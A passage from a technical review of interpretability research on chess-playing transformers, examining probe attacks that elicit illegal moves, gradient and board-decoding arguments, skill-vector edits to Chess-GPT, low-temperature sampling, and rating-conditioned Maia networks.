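| Model's favourite move | 17.2 | 28.7 | 20.3 | 24.4 | 35.1 |
| Random move | 67.3 | 10.7 | 24.4 | 36.0 | 49.5 |

None of the 24 models is sound. The Lichess model looks much safer than the one trained on random games until it starts from unfamiliar positions. Balogh and Jelasity think the model normally brings games back towards the kind it was trained on, because it predicts good moves as well as legal ones. The random openings are both longer and stranger than the original ones, but the failure rates leave little doubt that the model's 99.85% depends on playing ordinary games.

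The table shows the Lichess model failing in 28.7% of games when White plays the model's own top-ranked moves, but this figure is misleading because illegal moves account for only 3.0 percentage points of it. In 21.2% of games, the model wrongly predicts that the game is over. Most human games on Lichess end early, usually by resignation, so the model may just be predicting a resignation.

### Is the attack on the probe weak?

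Balogh and Jelasity's first argument against a causal role for the decoded board is that attacking the probe is a poor way to make a model play illegal moves. Against both models in the table, it does worse than playing random moves. They confirmed that the attack works on the probe itself, which was considerably less accurate under attack than on ordinary games.

But against the Random-10M model, the random opponent's games averaged 106.5 moves after the opening, while the probe attacker's averaged 43.9. The probe attacker also succeeded less often, so many of its games must have ended early in a legal way, such as checkmate. The model therefore had far fewer chances to make a mistake against the probe attacker.

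Balogh and Jelasity separately report how many games ended with an illegal move and how many ended with a false prediction that the game was over. Dividing the first figure by the average game length gives a rough illegal-move rate per move for the Random-10M model.

| White's choice of move | Games ending in an illegal move (%) | Average length (moves) | Illegal moves per 1,000 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
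| Highest chance of an illegal reply | 44.5 | 51.5 | 8.6 |
| Largest probe error | 13.4 | 43.9 | 3.1 |
| Least likely move | 25.6 | 96.7 | 2.6 |
| Model's favourite move | 6.0 | 46.7 | 1.3 |
| Random move | 9.3 | 106.5 | 0.9 |

By this measure, the probe attack is about 3.5 times as effective as random play. Even without adjusting for game length, it produced more illegal moves than random play in 11 of the 12 models trained on random games. Its overall success rate is poor because that rate also counts other failures, and the model had more time to make those in the random opponent's longer games.

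The rate is crude, since mistakes aren't equally likely throughout a game, and it doesn't prove that the decoded board causes the illegal moves. Playing the model's least expected moves works nearly as well, so unusual positions might cause errors in the probe and the model separately. But for the Random-10M model, the weakness of the attack isn't good evidence that the decoded board and the illegal moves are unconnected. The evidence for that is stronger in the Lichess model after 60 random moves, where attacking the probe succeeds half as often as random play, although game length may also explain some of that gap.

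The attack also counts every square equally. An error about a distant pawn adds as much to the probe's loss as an error about the piece attacking the king, but only the second is likely to affect the next move. A better attack would choose positions where some moves are legal on the decoded board but illegal on the real one.

These attacks change the game itself, so the text, the real board and the decoded board all change together. Li and colleagues avoided this in Othello by editing the activations and leaving the text alone. Balogh and Jelasity do not edit activations in their main experiments or appendices.

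### Nearly orthogonal gradients

Their second argument compares the gradient of the model's next-token loss with the gradient of the probe's loss on the board, both taken with respect to the residual stream at the last layer. If both losses depended on the same part of the stream, the gradients should often point in similar directions.

Balogh and Jelasity measured the cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between the gradients on 10,000 games for each model. The averages ranged from 0.966 to 1.000, so the gradients were nearly perpendicular. They concluded that the model's output and the probe rely on independent parts of the residual stream.

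The highest average cosine similarity in the study, 0.034 for the Lichess model, suggests a small but consistent alignment, unless something else in the stream produces it. Two random directions in this many dimensions would also be nearly perpendicular, with a similarity typically about 0.036 in size. But random similarities are as often negative as positive, so their average over 10,000 independent pairs would typically be within about 0.0004 of zero. Shuffling the probe's weights and repeating the measurement would help test whether something else produces the alignment. Chawla and colleagues used a similar control when they compared probe directions in Othello models, but Balogh and Jelasity report no such control.

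Even perfectly perpendicular gradients at the last layer wouldn't show that the model ignores the board. Take a stream with two numbers, where the first represents a pawn on c2 and the second is the score for moving it. Suppose one layer adds twice the first number to the second:

(x₁, x₂) → (x₁, x₂ + 2x₁)

After this layer, the output depends only on the second number and the probe only on the first. Their gradients point along (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the cosine distance is 1. Before the layer, the output is x₂ + 2x₁, so its gradient is (2, 1), while the probe's is still (1, 0). The cosine similarity is then 2/√5, or about 0.89, and the distance is about 0.11.

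The same network therefore looks heavily dependent on the board at one layer and independent of it at the next. At the last layer, the model has finished computing its move, so any board information left in the residual stream can affect the output only if it overlaps with the directions for particular tokens. A model that had just used the board to choose a move could easily produce the gradients that Balogh and Jelasity found.

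This explanation fits the single-layer edits by Karvonen in chess and by Hazineh and colleagues in Othello, which worked in the middle layers but had almost no effect at the last one. Someone who examined only the last layer of Chess-GPT would probably have concluded that the board representation had no causal role in that model either.

### Illegal moves and the board they fit

The third argument is based on the illegal moves that the probe attack produced. If a wrong internal board causes such a move, the move should be legal on that wrong board. For example, a model that mistakenly represents f7 as empty might move a bishop through it, which is illegal on the real board but legal on the board the model represents.

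In their table caption, Balogh and Jelasity define the ratio as the share of illegal moves that are legal on the decoded board, but in the text they define it as the share that are also illegal there. The values are low for the large datasets, including 0.144 for the Random-10M model and 0.193 for the Lichess model with ordinary training.

Only the caption's definition fits the paper's argument. Under it, a wrong decoded board could explain about 19% of the Lichess model's illegal moves, while the other 81% are illegal on the decoded board too. Under the text's definition, a wrong board would explain 81% of them, which would be evidence for a causal role. The jointly trained models also support the caption's definition. On ordinary games, the joint probe for the Lichess data reads essentially every square correctly, so an illegal move should almost always be illegal on the decoded board as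 well. The ratio for this model is 0.023, which is consistent with the caption's definition.

The ratio is higher for models trained on the two smallest datasets, ranging from 0.258 to 0.575. These models also have less accurate probes, and some illegal moves will be legal by chance on a decoded board with many errors. Even the probe for the ordinary Lichess model misreads about two squares per board on average (64 × 0.0302 ≈ 1.9). Balogh and Jelasity don't estimate how often an illegal move would fit the decoded board by chance, so it isn't clear whether 19% is a lot.

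The probe's choice of labels may add some error. It labels pieces as white or black on both players' turns, the combination that made linear probes fail in Othello. It works much better here, with 97.0% accuracy on all squares for the Lichess model, but its accuracy falls to 91.8% on squares that contain a piece or that the probe labels as occupied. Balogh and Jelasity note that the many empty squares late in a game inflate the overall accuracy. A probe that misses pieces at the last layer may fail to show the board that the model used earlier.

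A model can also represent the board correctly and still make an illegal move. Balogh and Jelasity sorted the errors into seven types and found that two were always among the most common. In one, the model tries to move a piece that can't currently move, perhaps because it is blocked or the king is in check. The other covers mistakes such as jumping over pieces or castling illegally. They say that only attempts to move a nonexistent piece or an opponent's piece clearly show that the model has the board wrong. The most effective opponent mainly provoked errors that could come from a poor grasp of the rules.

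### Training the model to show its board

The jointly trained models are the strongest evidence against a simple link between board and move. On the Lichess data, joint training raised the probe's accuracy from 97.0% to nearly 100%, but the model's legal move rate in ordinary games fell from 99.85% to 99.83%. The strongest opponent succeeded in about 35% of games, compared with about 38.5% without joint training. If errors in the internal board caused most illegal moves, correcting the board should have helped more.

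Training the model jointly with a probe at the last layer also changes the earlier layers, because they have to supply the information, so it isn't enough to object that joint training came too late in the network. The ordinary model may already have had an accurate board in its middle layers, with some of the information lost or changed in form by the last layer. Joint training would then have preserved the board for the probe without improving the version the model uses. Alternatively, the jointly trained model may have computed a second, more accurate board that only the probe uses. Probing every layer of both models would help distinguish these cases.

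Balogh and Jelasity also collected every move to which a model gave at least 1% probability and compared this set with the legal moves on the real board and on the decoded board. They scored each comparison by dividing the number of moves in both sets by the number in either. The decoded board often matched the real rules much better than the model's own moves did, especially with joint training.

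For models of human play, this score drops when a model leaves out bad but legal moves, as well as when it proposes illegal ones. If a position has 30 legal moves and good players would consider only five, a model that gives at least 1% probability to those five moves alone scores 5/30, or 0.17, without proposing anything illegal. The comparison is fairer for models trained on random games or on equal probabilities for all legal moves.

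### Games longer than 150 moves

Many of the models become extremely unreliable once a game passes 150 moves, the maximum length in their training data. Balogh and Jelasity call this alarming and take it as a sign that the models don't use abstract board representations, which should work for games of any length.

This effect probably explains many of the failures of models trained to give every legal move equal probability. The Lichess version failed in 91.4% of games against random play, but illegal moves accounted for only 15.1 percentage points and false endings for 1.6. Its games averaged 131.7 moves after the ten-move opening, so a large share must have come close to the limit or passed it. Before the limit, such models were often harder to make fail than ordinary ones.

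Position vectors could explain the collapse more simply. GPT-2-style models add a learned vector to each token to mark its position in the text. At two tokens per move, a 150-move game uses about 300 of these vectors, and training never adjusts the later ones to suit chess. After move 150, each new token therefore gets an essentially arbitrary vector, which could disrupt the model even if its internal board is accurate.

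Balogh and Jelasity's appendix supports this explanation. They trained another 24 models with the LLaMA architecture, which encodes position in the sequence by rotating vectors instead of learning a separate vector for each position. Some of these models could make legal moves beyond move 150, which the researchers suspect is due to the different treatment of position. However, the LLaMA models were still biased toward the training length and were less sound overall. The strongest opponent succeeded against the ordinary Lichess version in 65.9% of games. Learned position vectors can explain the sudden collapse but not the earlier mistakes.

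### Testing the middle layers

Karvonen's results are compatible with the results of these attacks. Editing a middle layer shows that board information there affects how later layers compute a move. It doesn't show that later layers use this information correctly in every position, or that errors in the represented board cause most of the model's mistakes. Balogh and Jelasity show that a model can play illegal moves even when the board can be decoded from its activations, but their last-layer tests can't rule out a causal role for the board earlier in the network.

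Edits may force the model to respond to a signal more strongly than it normally would. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that editing every layer has the greatest effect but may intervene too much. Karvonen's single edit at layer 5 reduces this concern for Chess-GPT, though it needed a larger scale than the edits spread over several layers.

A model might also use its board representation in some positions and shortcuts in others. Nanda and colleagues found that, late in Othello games, legal moves appeared inside the model before the full board did, even when they checked only the squares that make each move legal. Chess models may have similar shortcuts that work in ordinary games but fail in the positions an attacker finds.

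The most useful next experiment would repeat Karvonen's deletions on the models that Balogh and Jelasity attacked. Balogh and Jelasity have published the trained models and the probes they later fitted in *chess-models*, so this would mainly require new probes for the middle layers. If subtracting a piece's vector at layers 3 to 7 makes most of the Lichess model's moves legal on the board without that piece, and subtracting random vectors or other pieces' vectors does not, the model uses its decoded board despite the last-layer results. If the edits fail across a reasonable range of layers and scales, the two sets of results really do disagree, and something about the models must explain it.

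Repeating the gradient test at each layer would take less compute. If the model uses its board representation in the middle of the network, the two gradients should align more there than at the end, and more than they do with shuffled probe weights.

Neither test would show whether wrong boards cause the illegal moves. To find out, one could decode the board from a middle layer in positions where an opponent forces the model into an illegal move. Where the decoded board is wrong, an edit could restore the correct pieces without changing the text. If the model then plays a legal move, the wrong board probably caused the mistake. If it repeats the illegal move, the mistake more likely comes from how it turns a position into a move.

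## Raising and lowering playing strength with a skill vector

Karvonen also edited Chess-GPT's estimate of the players' skill. In games that began with 20 random moves, adding a vector for high skill raised the 16-layer model's score against a weak setting of Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2%. In games from the normal starting position, subtracting the vector cut the score from 69.6% to 11.9%. However, the scores may have changed for many reasons other than a changed estimate of skill.

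### Why a move predictor should estimate strength

A model that predicts human moves does better if it can tell what sort of player is moving. Let e stand for the player's rating and "history" for the game so far. The probability of the next token is then an average over all possible ratings:

p(next | history) = Σₑ p(e | history) × p(next | history, e)

Here p(e | history) is the probability of rating e given the moves so far, and p(next | history, e) is the probability of each next move for a player with that rating.

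Suppose there are only two kinds of player, equally common. Strong players find the best move 60% of the time and weak players find it 30% of the time, so at the start of the game a good predictor gives the best move a probability of 45%. Each time the player misses the best move, the odds that the player is strong shrink by a factor of 0.4/0.7. After ten misses they are

(0.4/0.7)¹⁰ ≈ 0.0037

or about 1 to 270, and the predictor should give the best move a probability of only 30.1%. If the player really is weak, this change lowers the average training loss on that choice from 0.658 to 0.611. Training therefore rewards a model for estimating strength, even though the text never mentions it.

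A model that makes this calculation correctly will play badly after a bad start, even if it could find better moves. Under the same formula, an ideal skill edit would shift p(e | history) towards higher ratings and leave p(next | history, e) unchanged. In the example, this could raise the chance of the best move from 30% to 60% but no further, because the edit doesn't improve the model's predictions of how strong players move.

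*I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect a network to store a readable rating, although the network could produce the right average without one. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the final representation of a next-token predictor is approximately a linear function of log p(c | text), where c is the hidden variable behind the text. A linear probe could then read the log odds that a player is strong, and adding a vector would change those log odds by a fixed amount. After ten misses the log odds are ln 0.0037, or −5.6, so a vector worth +5.6 would make the model treat strong and weak players as equally likely again.

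Their theory fits chess only loosely. It assumes that the next token depends only on the hidden variable c, so c has to include the position as well as the rating. The approximation also works best when the text almost determines c, but a few dozen moves leave the rating uncertain.

### Decoding the players' ratings

Karvonen first trained a linear probe to predict White's rating as a number. He used activations from turns 25 to 35, since skill is hard to judge from the first few moves. The average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network. He dropped this version because White's rating is between 1,550 and 1,900 in most of the games, so even a poor method looks accurate. Always guessing 1,725, for example, would be off by at most 175 points in those games.

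He then used the probe to sort players into those below 1,550 and those above 2,050. A player rated 500 points higher than an opponent should score about 95%. The probe classified 90.5% of players correctly on the 16-layer model and 88.6% on the 8-layer model, compared with 69.3% and 70.2% on untrained networks of the same sizes.

This task leaves out the middle of the range, where most of the training games are, so the 90.5% result doesn't show how finely the model distinguishes between ordinary players. The abandoned regression is a better measure of that, and training the model reduced the probe's error on it by only 30%.

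It is also unclear why probes on untrained networks reach 70% accuracy. If one skill group were larger, always guessing it would beat a coin toss, but Karvonen doesn't give the group sizes. An untrained network's activations also retain some information about the characters in the game transcript. If weak and strong players differ in how often they capture or give check, a probe could use that. Karvonen calls it peculiar that the probes do better in the deeper layers of untrained networks, and leaves the question open.

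The probe may also get some of its information from the other player's moves. Lichess tends to pair people with similar ratings, so Black's blunders are evidence about White's rating too. A vector built from such games could represent the quality of the whole game rather than the strength of one side.

On the trained models, the rating probe was most accurate at the last layer, whereas the board probes peaked earlier. Karvonen hypothesises that the model computes the board state and a range of possible moves while separately estimating skill, then uses the skill estimate in the final layers to help choose among those moves.

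### Building the vector

Karvonen built the skill vector in two ways. One uses the probe, which has a column of 512 weights for "high skill" and another for "low skill":

v = w(high) − w(low)

For the other, he used contrastive activations from 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak players, again between turns 25 and 35:

v = mean x (strong games) − mean x (weak games)

He did this separately at each layer. The table gives the layers and scales that worked best, with layers counted from 1.

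| Model | Aim | Contrastive activations | Probe weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | raise skill | layers 5–8, scale 0.1 | layers 6–8, scale 0.6 |
| 16 layers | raise skill | layers 12–16, scale 0.1 | layers 14–16, scale 2.5 |
| 8 layers | lower skill | layers 4–8, scale −0.2 | layers 6–8, scale −1.2 |
| 16 layers | lower skill | layers 2–16, scale −0.1 | layers 8–16, scale −1.1 |

The scales for the two methods are in different units. For the probe vectors, the scale is a distance, as in the board edits. Karvonen did not rescale the contrastive vectors, so a scale of 0.1 moves the stream by a tenth of the average gap between weak and strong games.

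The edits at successive layers add up. If the contrastive vectors are similar from layer to layer, the edits that raise skill move the stream by a total of 0.4 times that gap in the smaller model and 0.5 times in the larger one. The edits that lower skill move it by 1.0 and 1.5 times the gap, which is two and a half to three times as far. This difference in size matters when comparing the edits' effects on the results.

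The best settings all include the last layer, where deleting a piece had almost no effect. This is compatible with Karvonen's idea that the model uses its skill estimate in late layers. But he doesn't report skill edits at single layers, and the last layer probably contributes little by itself. A fixed vector added there changes the scores of the 32 characters in much the same way in every position, so it can't favor the good move in a particular position.

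Karvonen applied the edit by adding the vector to a bias, a constant that each layer already adds to the stream at every token. This takes no extra computation. The edit applies throughout the game, and he observed that it was effective at all stages, including the opening, although the vector comes from turns 25 to 35.

An edit that is too large ruins the model's output, so Karvonen required more than 98% of the edited model's moves to be legal, whether he was raising or lowering its skill.

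### Scores against Stockfish

Chess-GPT played 5,000 games in each setting against Stockfish 16 at level 0, its weakest. Half of the settings used the normal starting position, and the other half began with 20 random moves, ten by each side. The model can read only a limited amount of text, so Karvonen stopped each game at turn 90 and used Stockfish to evaluate the position. An advantage of more than one pawn counted as a win, and anything less counted as a draw, worth half a win.

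Percentages are a poor way to compare these edits, because a score is harder to raise when it is already high. The Elo system converts an expected score p into a rating difference:

d = 400 log₁₀(p/(1 − p))

For the unedited 16-layer model, 69.6% gives 400 log₁₀(0.696/0.304), or 144 points above Stockfish. With the vector added, 72.3% gives 167 points, a gain of 23. The last two columns of the table give these changes for each edit.

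| Model and start | No edit (%) | Vector added (%) | Vector subtracted (%) | Rating change, added | Rating change, subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 | +23 | −492 |
| 8 layers, normal | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 | +36 | −491 |
| 16 layers, random | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 | +232 | −202 |
| 8 layers, random | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 | +155 | −279 |

Karvonen stresses that the edit multiplied the larger model's score after random moves by 2.6. That ratio is large mainly because the starting score was low. The same gain of 232 rating points would raise a score of 69.6% to only about 90%, a factor of 1.3.

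Chance could account for much of the smallest gain, which was 23 points. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026), a report on a new chess transformer, uses the same conversion and gives a 95% margin of error of about 21 points for 2,000 games. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of games, so it should be about 13 points for 5,000 games and 19 for the difference between two such results, only slightly less than the gain. Karvonen also tried various layers and scales and reported the best, which favours lucky results unless he chose them on separate games. The changes of 155 points or more are far too large to be explained by chance or by this selection.

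Karvonen writes that contrastive activations beat probe weights in all of the skill tests. His figures for raising skill support this, although the gap was small for the larger model after random moves, which scored 43.2% with contrastive activations and 42.2% with probe weights. The smaller model scored 31.3% and 24.7%. His figures for lowering skill contradict the claim. From the normal start, the probe vectors brought the scores down to 7.9% and 3.8%, below the 11.9% and 5.5% in the table for contrastive activations. He may have been using another measure of success, such as the share of legal moves.

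### How strong the model is to begin with

Karvonen suggests that the vector helped so little in games from the normal starting position because the average rating in the training games is 1,690, above the model's own level. The mixture formula gives the same prediction. If the model's estimate of the players' skill is already above its own level, raising that estimate doesn't help it find moves it can't compute.

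It is difficult to check whether the model is below 1,690. Karvonen bases his figure of 1,300 for Stockfish level 0 on the developers' rating of 1,320 with 120 seconds per move. In his own tests, giving Stockfish 100 times as long to think made little difference. If level 0 is at 1,300, the 16-layer model is at about 1,444. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, cite a range of 1,350 to 1,440 for level 0, which would put the model between about 1,490 and 1,580.

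Badanin's results imply a higher rating for the 16-layer Chess-GPT, about 1,670. His own model was rated 1,837 against a stronger setting of Stockfish, and it beat Chess-GPT over 200 games by a margin equivalent to 166 rating points. In those games, however, a chess program offered Chess-GPT only legal moves, and Chess-GPT always played the one it scored highest.

The training average comes from Lichess ratings, and Badanin warns that Stockfish's rating scale differs from Lichess's. Karvonen's explanation is plausible, but these numbers aren't enough to establish it. The mismatch in scales mostly doesn't affect the rating changes in the table, because each compares two results against the same opponent.

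### Weak play or damaged play

In games from the normal starting position, subtracting the vector lowered each model's rating by about 490 points. The models may have been imitating weaker players, but a large edit could also have damaged them. Baldwin found such damage in Othello, where his attempt to change which corner a player favoured disrupted the decoded board.

An edit could meet the 98% limit for legal moves and still damage the model. If 2% of its moves were illegal, the model would have a 45% chance (0.98⁴⁰) of playing 40 moves without an illegal one. If an illegal move lost the game, the model would forfeit more than half its games, even if it played no worse in the rest. If it could retry several times, illegal moves would hardly matter. Karvonen doesn't say how his games handled illegal moves or give the exact legal move rate for each edit.

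The size of the drop is reasonable for a change in skill. In the 8-layer model, the edits add up to roughly the average gap in the stream between the two groups of games. If Karvonen grouped the games as he did for the probe, the players in those groups differ by at least 500 rating points, and the model lost 491. This may be a coincidence, because moving the stream by the average gap need not change the model's rating by the difference between the players' ratings.

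A more direct test would compare the edited model's moves with those of weak human players. Beginners make recognisable mistakes, such as leaving a piece where the opponent can capture it without losing anything in return. If the edit lowers the model's estimate of skill, the edited model should predict beginners' moves better than the unedited model does, and experts' moves worse. If the edit instead damages the model, its predictions should get worse for both groups.

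Damage is a much less likely explanation for the improvements. Many changes can make a chess model play worse, but a disruptive change would rarely raise its share of the available score by 26 percentage points.

### Why random openings hurt Chess-GPT

Starting games with twenty random moves cut the larger model's score from 69.6% to 16.7%, a drop of 423 rating points, and the smaller model's from 49.6% to 15.7%, a drop of 289. Both scores fell further than unbalanced starting positions alone should cause. Random moves can leave one side winning before the model has made a choice, but that should pull the scores towards 50%, not far below it.

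Karvonen favours the explanation that the model is still predicting text correctly. People who open with ten senseless moves are bad at chess, so the most likely continuation is more bad chess. In *Manipulating Chess-GPT’s World Model*, he compares this with GPT-3, an early large language model that answered nonsense questions with nonsense. GPT-3 could also express doubt about such questions when prompted to, so its nonsense answers didn't show that it couldn't recognise them as nonsense.

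Alternatively, the model might play badly because its representation of the board becomes inaccurate when a game looks unlike those in its training data. This is a serious possibility because Balogh and Jelasity found that their own model trained on Lichess games failed more often after long random openings.

Karvonen supports the first explanation with his rating probe, which classified the players as weak in 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings, as we would expect from the mixture formula. But he trained the probe on ordinary human games, and it has only two possible outputs, so it must assign even unusual activations to one class or the other. If all random openings push the stream in a similar direction, they will all fall in the same class. The probe could therefore classify nearly all of these games the same way even if its output means very little for them.

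The edit is better evidence because it changed the results. The vector restored 55% of the rating points the larger model had lost and 54% of those the smaller one had lost. Even a model that ignored the random moves might not return to its normal score, because some of the positions would already be lost, so the vector may have restored a larger share of what was recoverable. The blog post does not establish whether the remaining loss comes from a failure to generalise to strange games or whether a better edit could recover it.

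Comparing the two models gives some further support for imitation. From the normal start, the larger model is 147 rating points stronger. After random moves, they score 16.7% and 15.7%, a difference of 13 rating points that could easily be chance. Similar scores are what we would expect if both models are imitating the same weak players. With the vector added, the larger model is ahead again, by 89 points. A loss of board tracking could also produce this pattern, but only if it cancelled the larger model's advantage almost exactly and the skill vector then restored most of it.

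### Unfamiliar positions without weak players

A third possibility is that a model may represent the board correctly and aim at strong play, but have learned too little about such positions. Mészáros and colleagues studied this with a 270-million-parameter transformer. It receives a complete description of the board, so it does not have to work out the position from a list of moves. It learned to copy Stockfish's choices, so its training did not teach it to imitate weak players.

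The training data excluded some positions, including those where a player has more pieces of one kind than at the start, such as three queens. The table shows how often the model's moves were legal and how often they matched Stockfish's top-ranked move.

| Positions | Legal (%) | Same as Stockfish's first choice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar kind | 100 | 56.3 |
| Extra pieces of one kind | 97.2 | 30.5 |
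| Shuffled starting positions | 96.5 | 22.7 |
| Familiar kind, puzzles | 100 | 70.5 |
| Unfamiliar kind, puzzles | 99.6 | 67.7 |

Unfamiliarity alone can therefore make a network choose worse moves while it still mostly obeys the rules. The size of the effect varies a lot, and puzzles with a single clear solution barely got harder. The figure for shuffled starting positions looks worse than it is, because many first moves are about equally good, and 88.8% of the model's choices there were among Stockfish's top ten.

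This could explain part of Chess-GPT's collapse, most plausibly the part that the skill vector didn't reverse. It doesn't explain why the vector helped, unless the vector does something other than change the model's estimate of skill.

### What else the vector might change

A contrastive vector contains every average difference between the two sets of games. At turn 30, strong players' games probably have more orderly positions as well as better moves than weak players' games. Adding the vector after a random opening might therefore improve play by making the activations more like those from normal games, which later layers can process well. This would support the tracking explanation, even though the vector is supposed to represent skill.

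Karvonen reports no comparison with a random vector, though one seems unlikely to raise the score. A more informative control would be a vector from games with random openings to ordinary games between weak players, which would make the game look normal without making the players look strong. If this vector raised the score as much as the skill vector did, the improvement would have little to do with skill.

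It would also help to run the board probe on games with random openings, with and without the skill vector. If the decoded board is accurate in both cases, poor board tracking didn't cause the collapse. If it is inaccurate and the vector improves it, the vector changes more than an estimate of skill. Karvonen has probes for both the board and the rating, but reports only the rating for these games. *Chessformer*, a student project by Malmborg and Östlund that also used 16 million human games, reports 99.2% legal moves in "random positions outside the training data". If those positions were reached by random play, the result suggests that a model like Chess-GPT can still track the board in such games. The phrase could also mean a random sample of positions from unseen human games, which would make the result irrelevant here.

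Chess-GPT's skill edit has no known independent replication. The closest comparison is Jiao and colleagues' work on Maia-2. When they amplified selected sparse autoencoder features at the model's lowest rating range, it played the best move 42.7% of the time, up from 14.4%, and its blunder rate fell from 52.5% to 32.1%. Amplifying random features in the same way raised the best-move rate only to 16.3%. Amplifying the selected features barely changed how well probes could decode chess concepts from the network, which suggests that the network already encoded the relevant knowledge when it played badly.

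This result makes hidden ability a more credible explanation for Chess-GPT, and the experiment includes the kind of control that Karvonen's lacks. But Jiao and colleagues amplified features connected with particular chess concepts, while Karvonen used a general direction from weak to strong play. Chess-GPT also has to infer the players' strength from their moves, which Maia-2 does not.

### Low-temperature sampling

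A model can also play above the level of its training games without any edit. Language models usually choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature T, each probability p changes to

p^(1/T) divided by the sum of all such terms

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities alone. As T approaches 0, the model almost always picks the most likely token.

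Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Transcendence* why lowering the sampling temperature can help. Suppose three players each find the best move half the time, and otherwise each makes a different mistake. A model trained on all three gives the best move a probability of 1/2 and each mistake 1/6. At temperature 1, it plays the moves with those probabilities. Temperature 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which raises the best move to 75%. Near temperature 0, the model almost always plays the best move, because the players agree on it more often than on any one mistake.

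They also prove that ordinary sampling can't produce this gain under their assumptions. If the model's predictions are a plain average of k players, its expected reward in any test is

R(model) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ)/k

and an average can't exceed its largest term. A model that samples at temperature 1 is therefore no better than the best player it learned from.

The proof assumes that every player is equally likely to have made each move, so the history carries no information about who is playing. The mixture formula drops this assumption, and Karvonen's probe is evidence that Chess-GPT doesn't weight players equally. Zhang and colleagues note that unequal weights might let a model beat its best source even without a lower temperature, for example if one player excels in openings and another in endgames and the model can identify which player's moves to predict. Estimating strength alone wouldn't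 be enough, since a model that puts all its weight on the best player still only matches that player.

### A test with capped ratings

Zhang and colleagues tested their theory on move-string models with 50 million parameters and a vocabulary of 32 characters, like the larger Chess-GPT. They trained three models, each only on games by players rated up to a set limit: 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500. They rated each model in 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, counting a game as lost if the model failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

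At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1,000 and 1,300 reached a rating of about 1,500, but the one capped at 1,500 did not exceed its cap.

The researchers looked more closely at the model capped at 1,000, using positions from 100 of its games. They compared its moves at each temperature with Stockfish's best move, and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move.

| Temperature | Best move chosen (%) | Chance of winning (%) |
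|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 22.6 | 37.8 |
| 0.75 | 25.1 | 38.8 |
| 0.001 | 29.6 | 40.0 |

An average gain of about two percentage points is small for one move, but most of it comes from a few positions where the gain is much larger. Avoiding one blunder at a critical moment can help more than playing many slightly better moves elsewhere.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of variety. In common positions, the moves of players rated up to 1,500 varied less than those of players rated up to 1,000. They suggest that a 1,000-rated player resembles a 1,500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1,500-rated player is not just a 2,000-rated player who makes random mistakes. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) states more generally that low temperature removes errors as long as they are uncorrelated. If 60% of players fall for the same trap, a model that always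 picks the most likely move will fall for it every time.

### Temperature and the skill vector

Lowering the temperature sharpens the average p(next | history), while a skill vector should change the weights p(e | history) inside that average. After a random opening, the model may give high weight to weak players who tend to make the same tempting mistake. Lowering the temperature would then make that mistake even more likely, while raising the skill estimate could make another move the most likely.

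The skill vector might act partly like a lower temperature. If strong players' choices vary less, adding a vector that points towards their games may also make the model's predictions more concentrated. Karvonen used a temperature of 1.0 in his board edits but doesn't give the temperature for the games against Stockfish. If it was also 1.0, some of the improvement may have come from making the model less random. This explanation is much weaker if the model always picked its most likely character, because making that character even more likely wouldn't change the choice.

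One could check this by playing the unedited model at several temperatures after random openings. If its best score comes close to 43.2%, the skill vector may be unnecessary. If the edited model wins more often than the unedited one at every temperature, the vector must change which moves the model prefers.

### Changing what the model learns

Training on stronger players' games can raise playing strength without editing the model. Badanin trained a model only on games in which both players were rated at least 1,800, and it reached a rating of 1,837. After further training on 26 million games by players rated at least 2,200, its rating rose to 1,890. He also removed some unused parts of the network before this second stage, so the stronger games may not account for the whole gain.

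His matches allow an indirect comparison of two older models. With every model choosing its highest-scoring legal move, his first model finished 166 rating points ahead of the 16-layer Chess-GPT and 363 points ahead of the model that Zhang and colleagues had capped at 1,500. Chess-GPT therefore seems to be about 200 points stronger than the capped model, although the two are the same size and read the same notation. Better training games are the obvious explanation, though their training also differed in other details.

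A designer can instead write the rating into the input. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes Allie, a model that learns one vector for a 500-rated player and another for a 3,000-rated player. For a rating k in between, it blends them:

e(k) = γ e(weak) + (1 − γ) e(strong), where γ = (3000 − k)/2500

For a 2,000-rated player, γ is 0.4. Moving along the line from the weak vector to the strong one is much like adding a skill vector, except that the network learns during training which skill level each point represents. Karvonen had to find such a direction in a trained model and choose its scale by trial and error.

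Unlike these methods, which all imitate someone, *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) continues training a chess network on the results of games it plays against itself. The network had learned from games in which a program searched ahead before each move, so without search it reached different positions from those in its training data. Self-play trains it on the positions its own moves lead to and rewards it for winning, whether or not its moves resemble anyone else's. *Beyond Search-Imitation* conjectures that this can restore good moves the network had ranked too low. Other researchers had made this correction by editing activations during play.

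## Chess networks that are told the player's rating

Chess-GPT has to infer a player's strength from the moves, so researchers can change its estimate only by changing the game's text or the activations. Networks that take the rating as an input allow a cleaner experiment, because researchers can change only the rating and keep the position and weights fixed. Any difference inside the network must then come from the rating.

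Researchers have run this experiment on Maia-2 and Maia-3, which predict the moves that people of a given rating would play. Both networks take the board position as input rather than a string of moves.

### Chess concepts at eleven skill levels

In Maia-2, a convolutional network first turns the board into features without using the rating. Two transformer blocks then process these features, and the ratings enter through their attention queries, which determine what information each attention head looks up:

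query = query from the position + W × (player's rating vector, opponent's rating vector)

A final linear layer, the policy head, turns the result into a score for every move. It is the same for all ratings.

Jiao and colleagues asked whether Maia-2 represents the board less accurately when it is given a low rating. They trained linear probes for 172 chess concepts at each of 11 skill levels, from below 1,100 to 2,000 and above. Each concept is a yes-or-no fact about the position, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen or whether the piece on e5 has more attackers than defenders.

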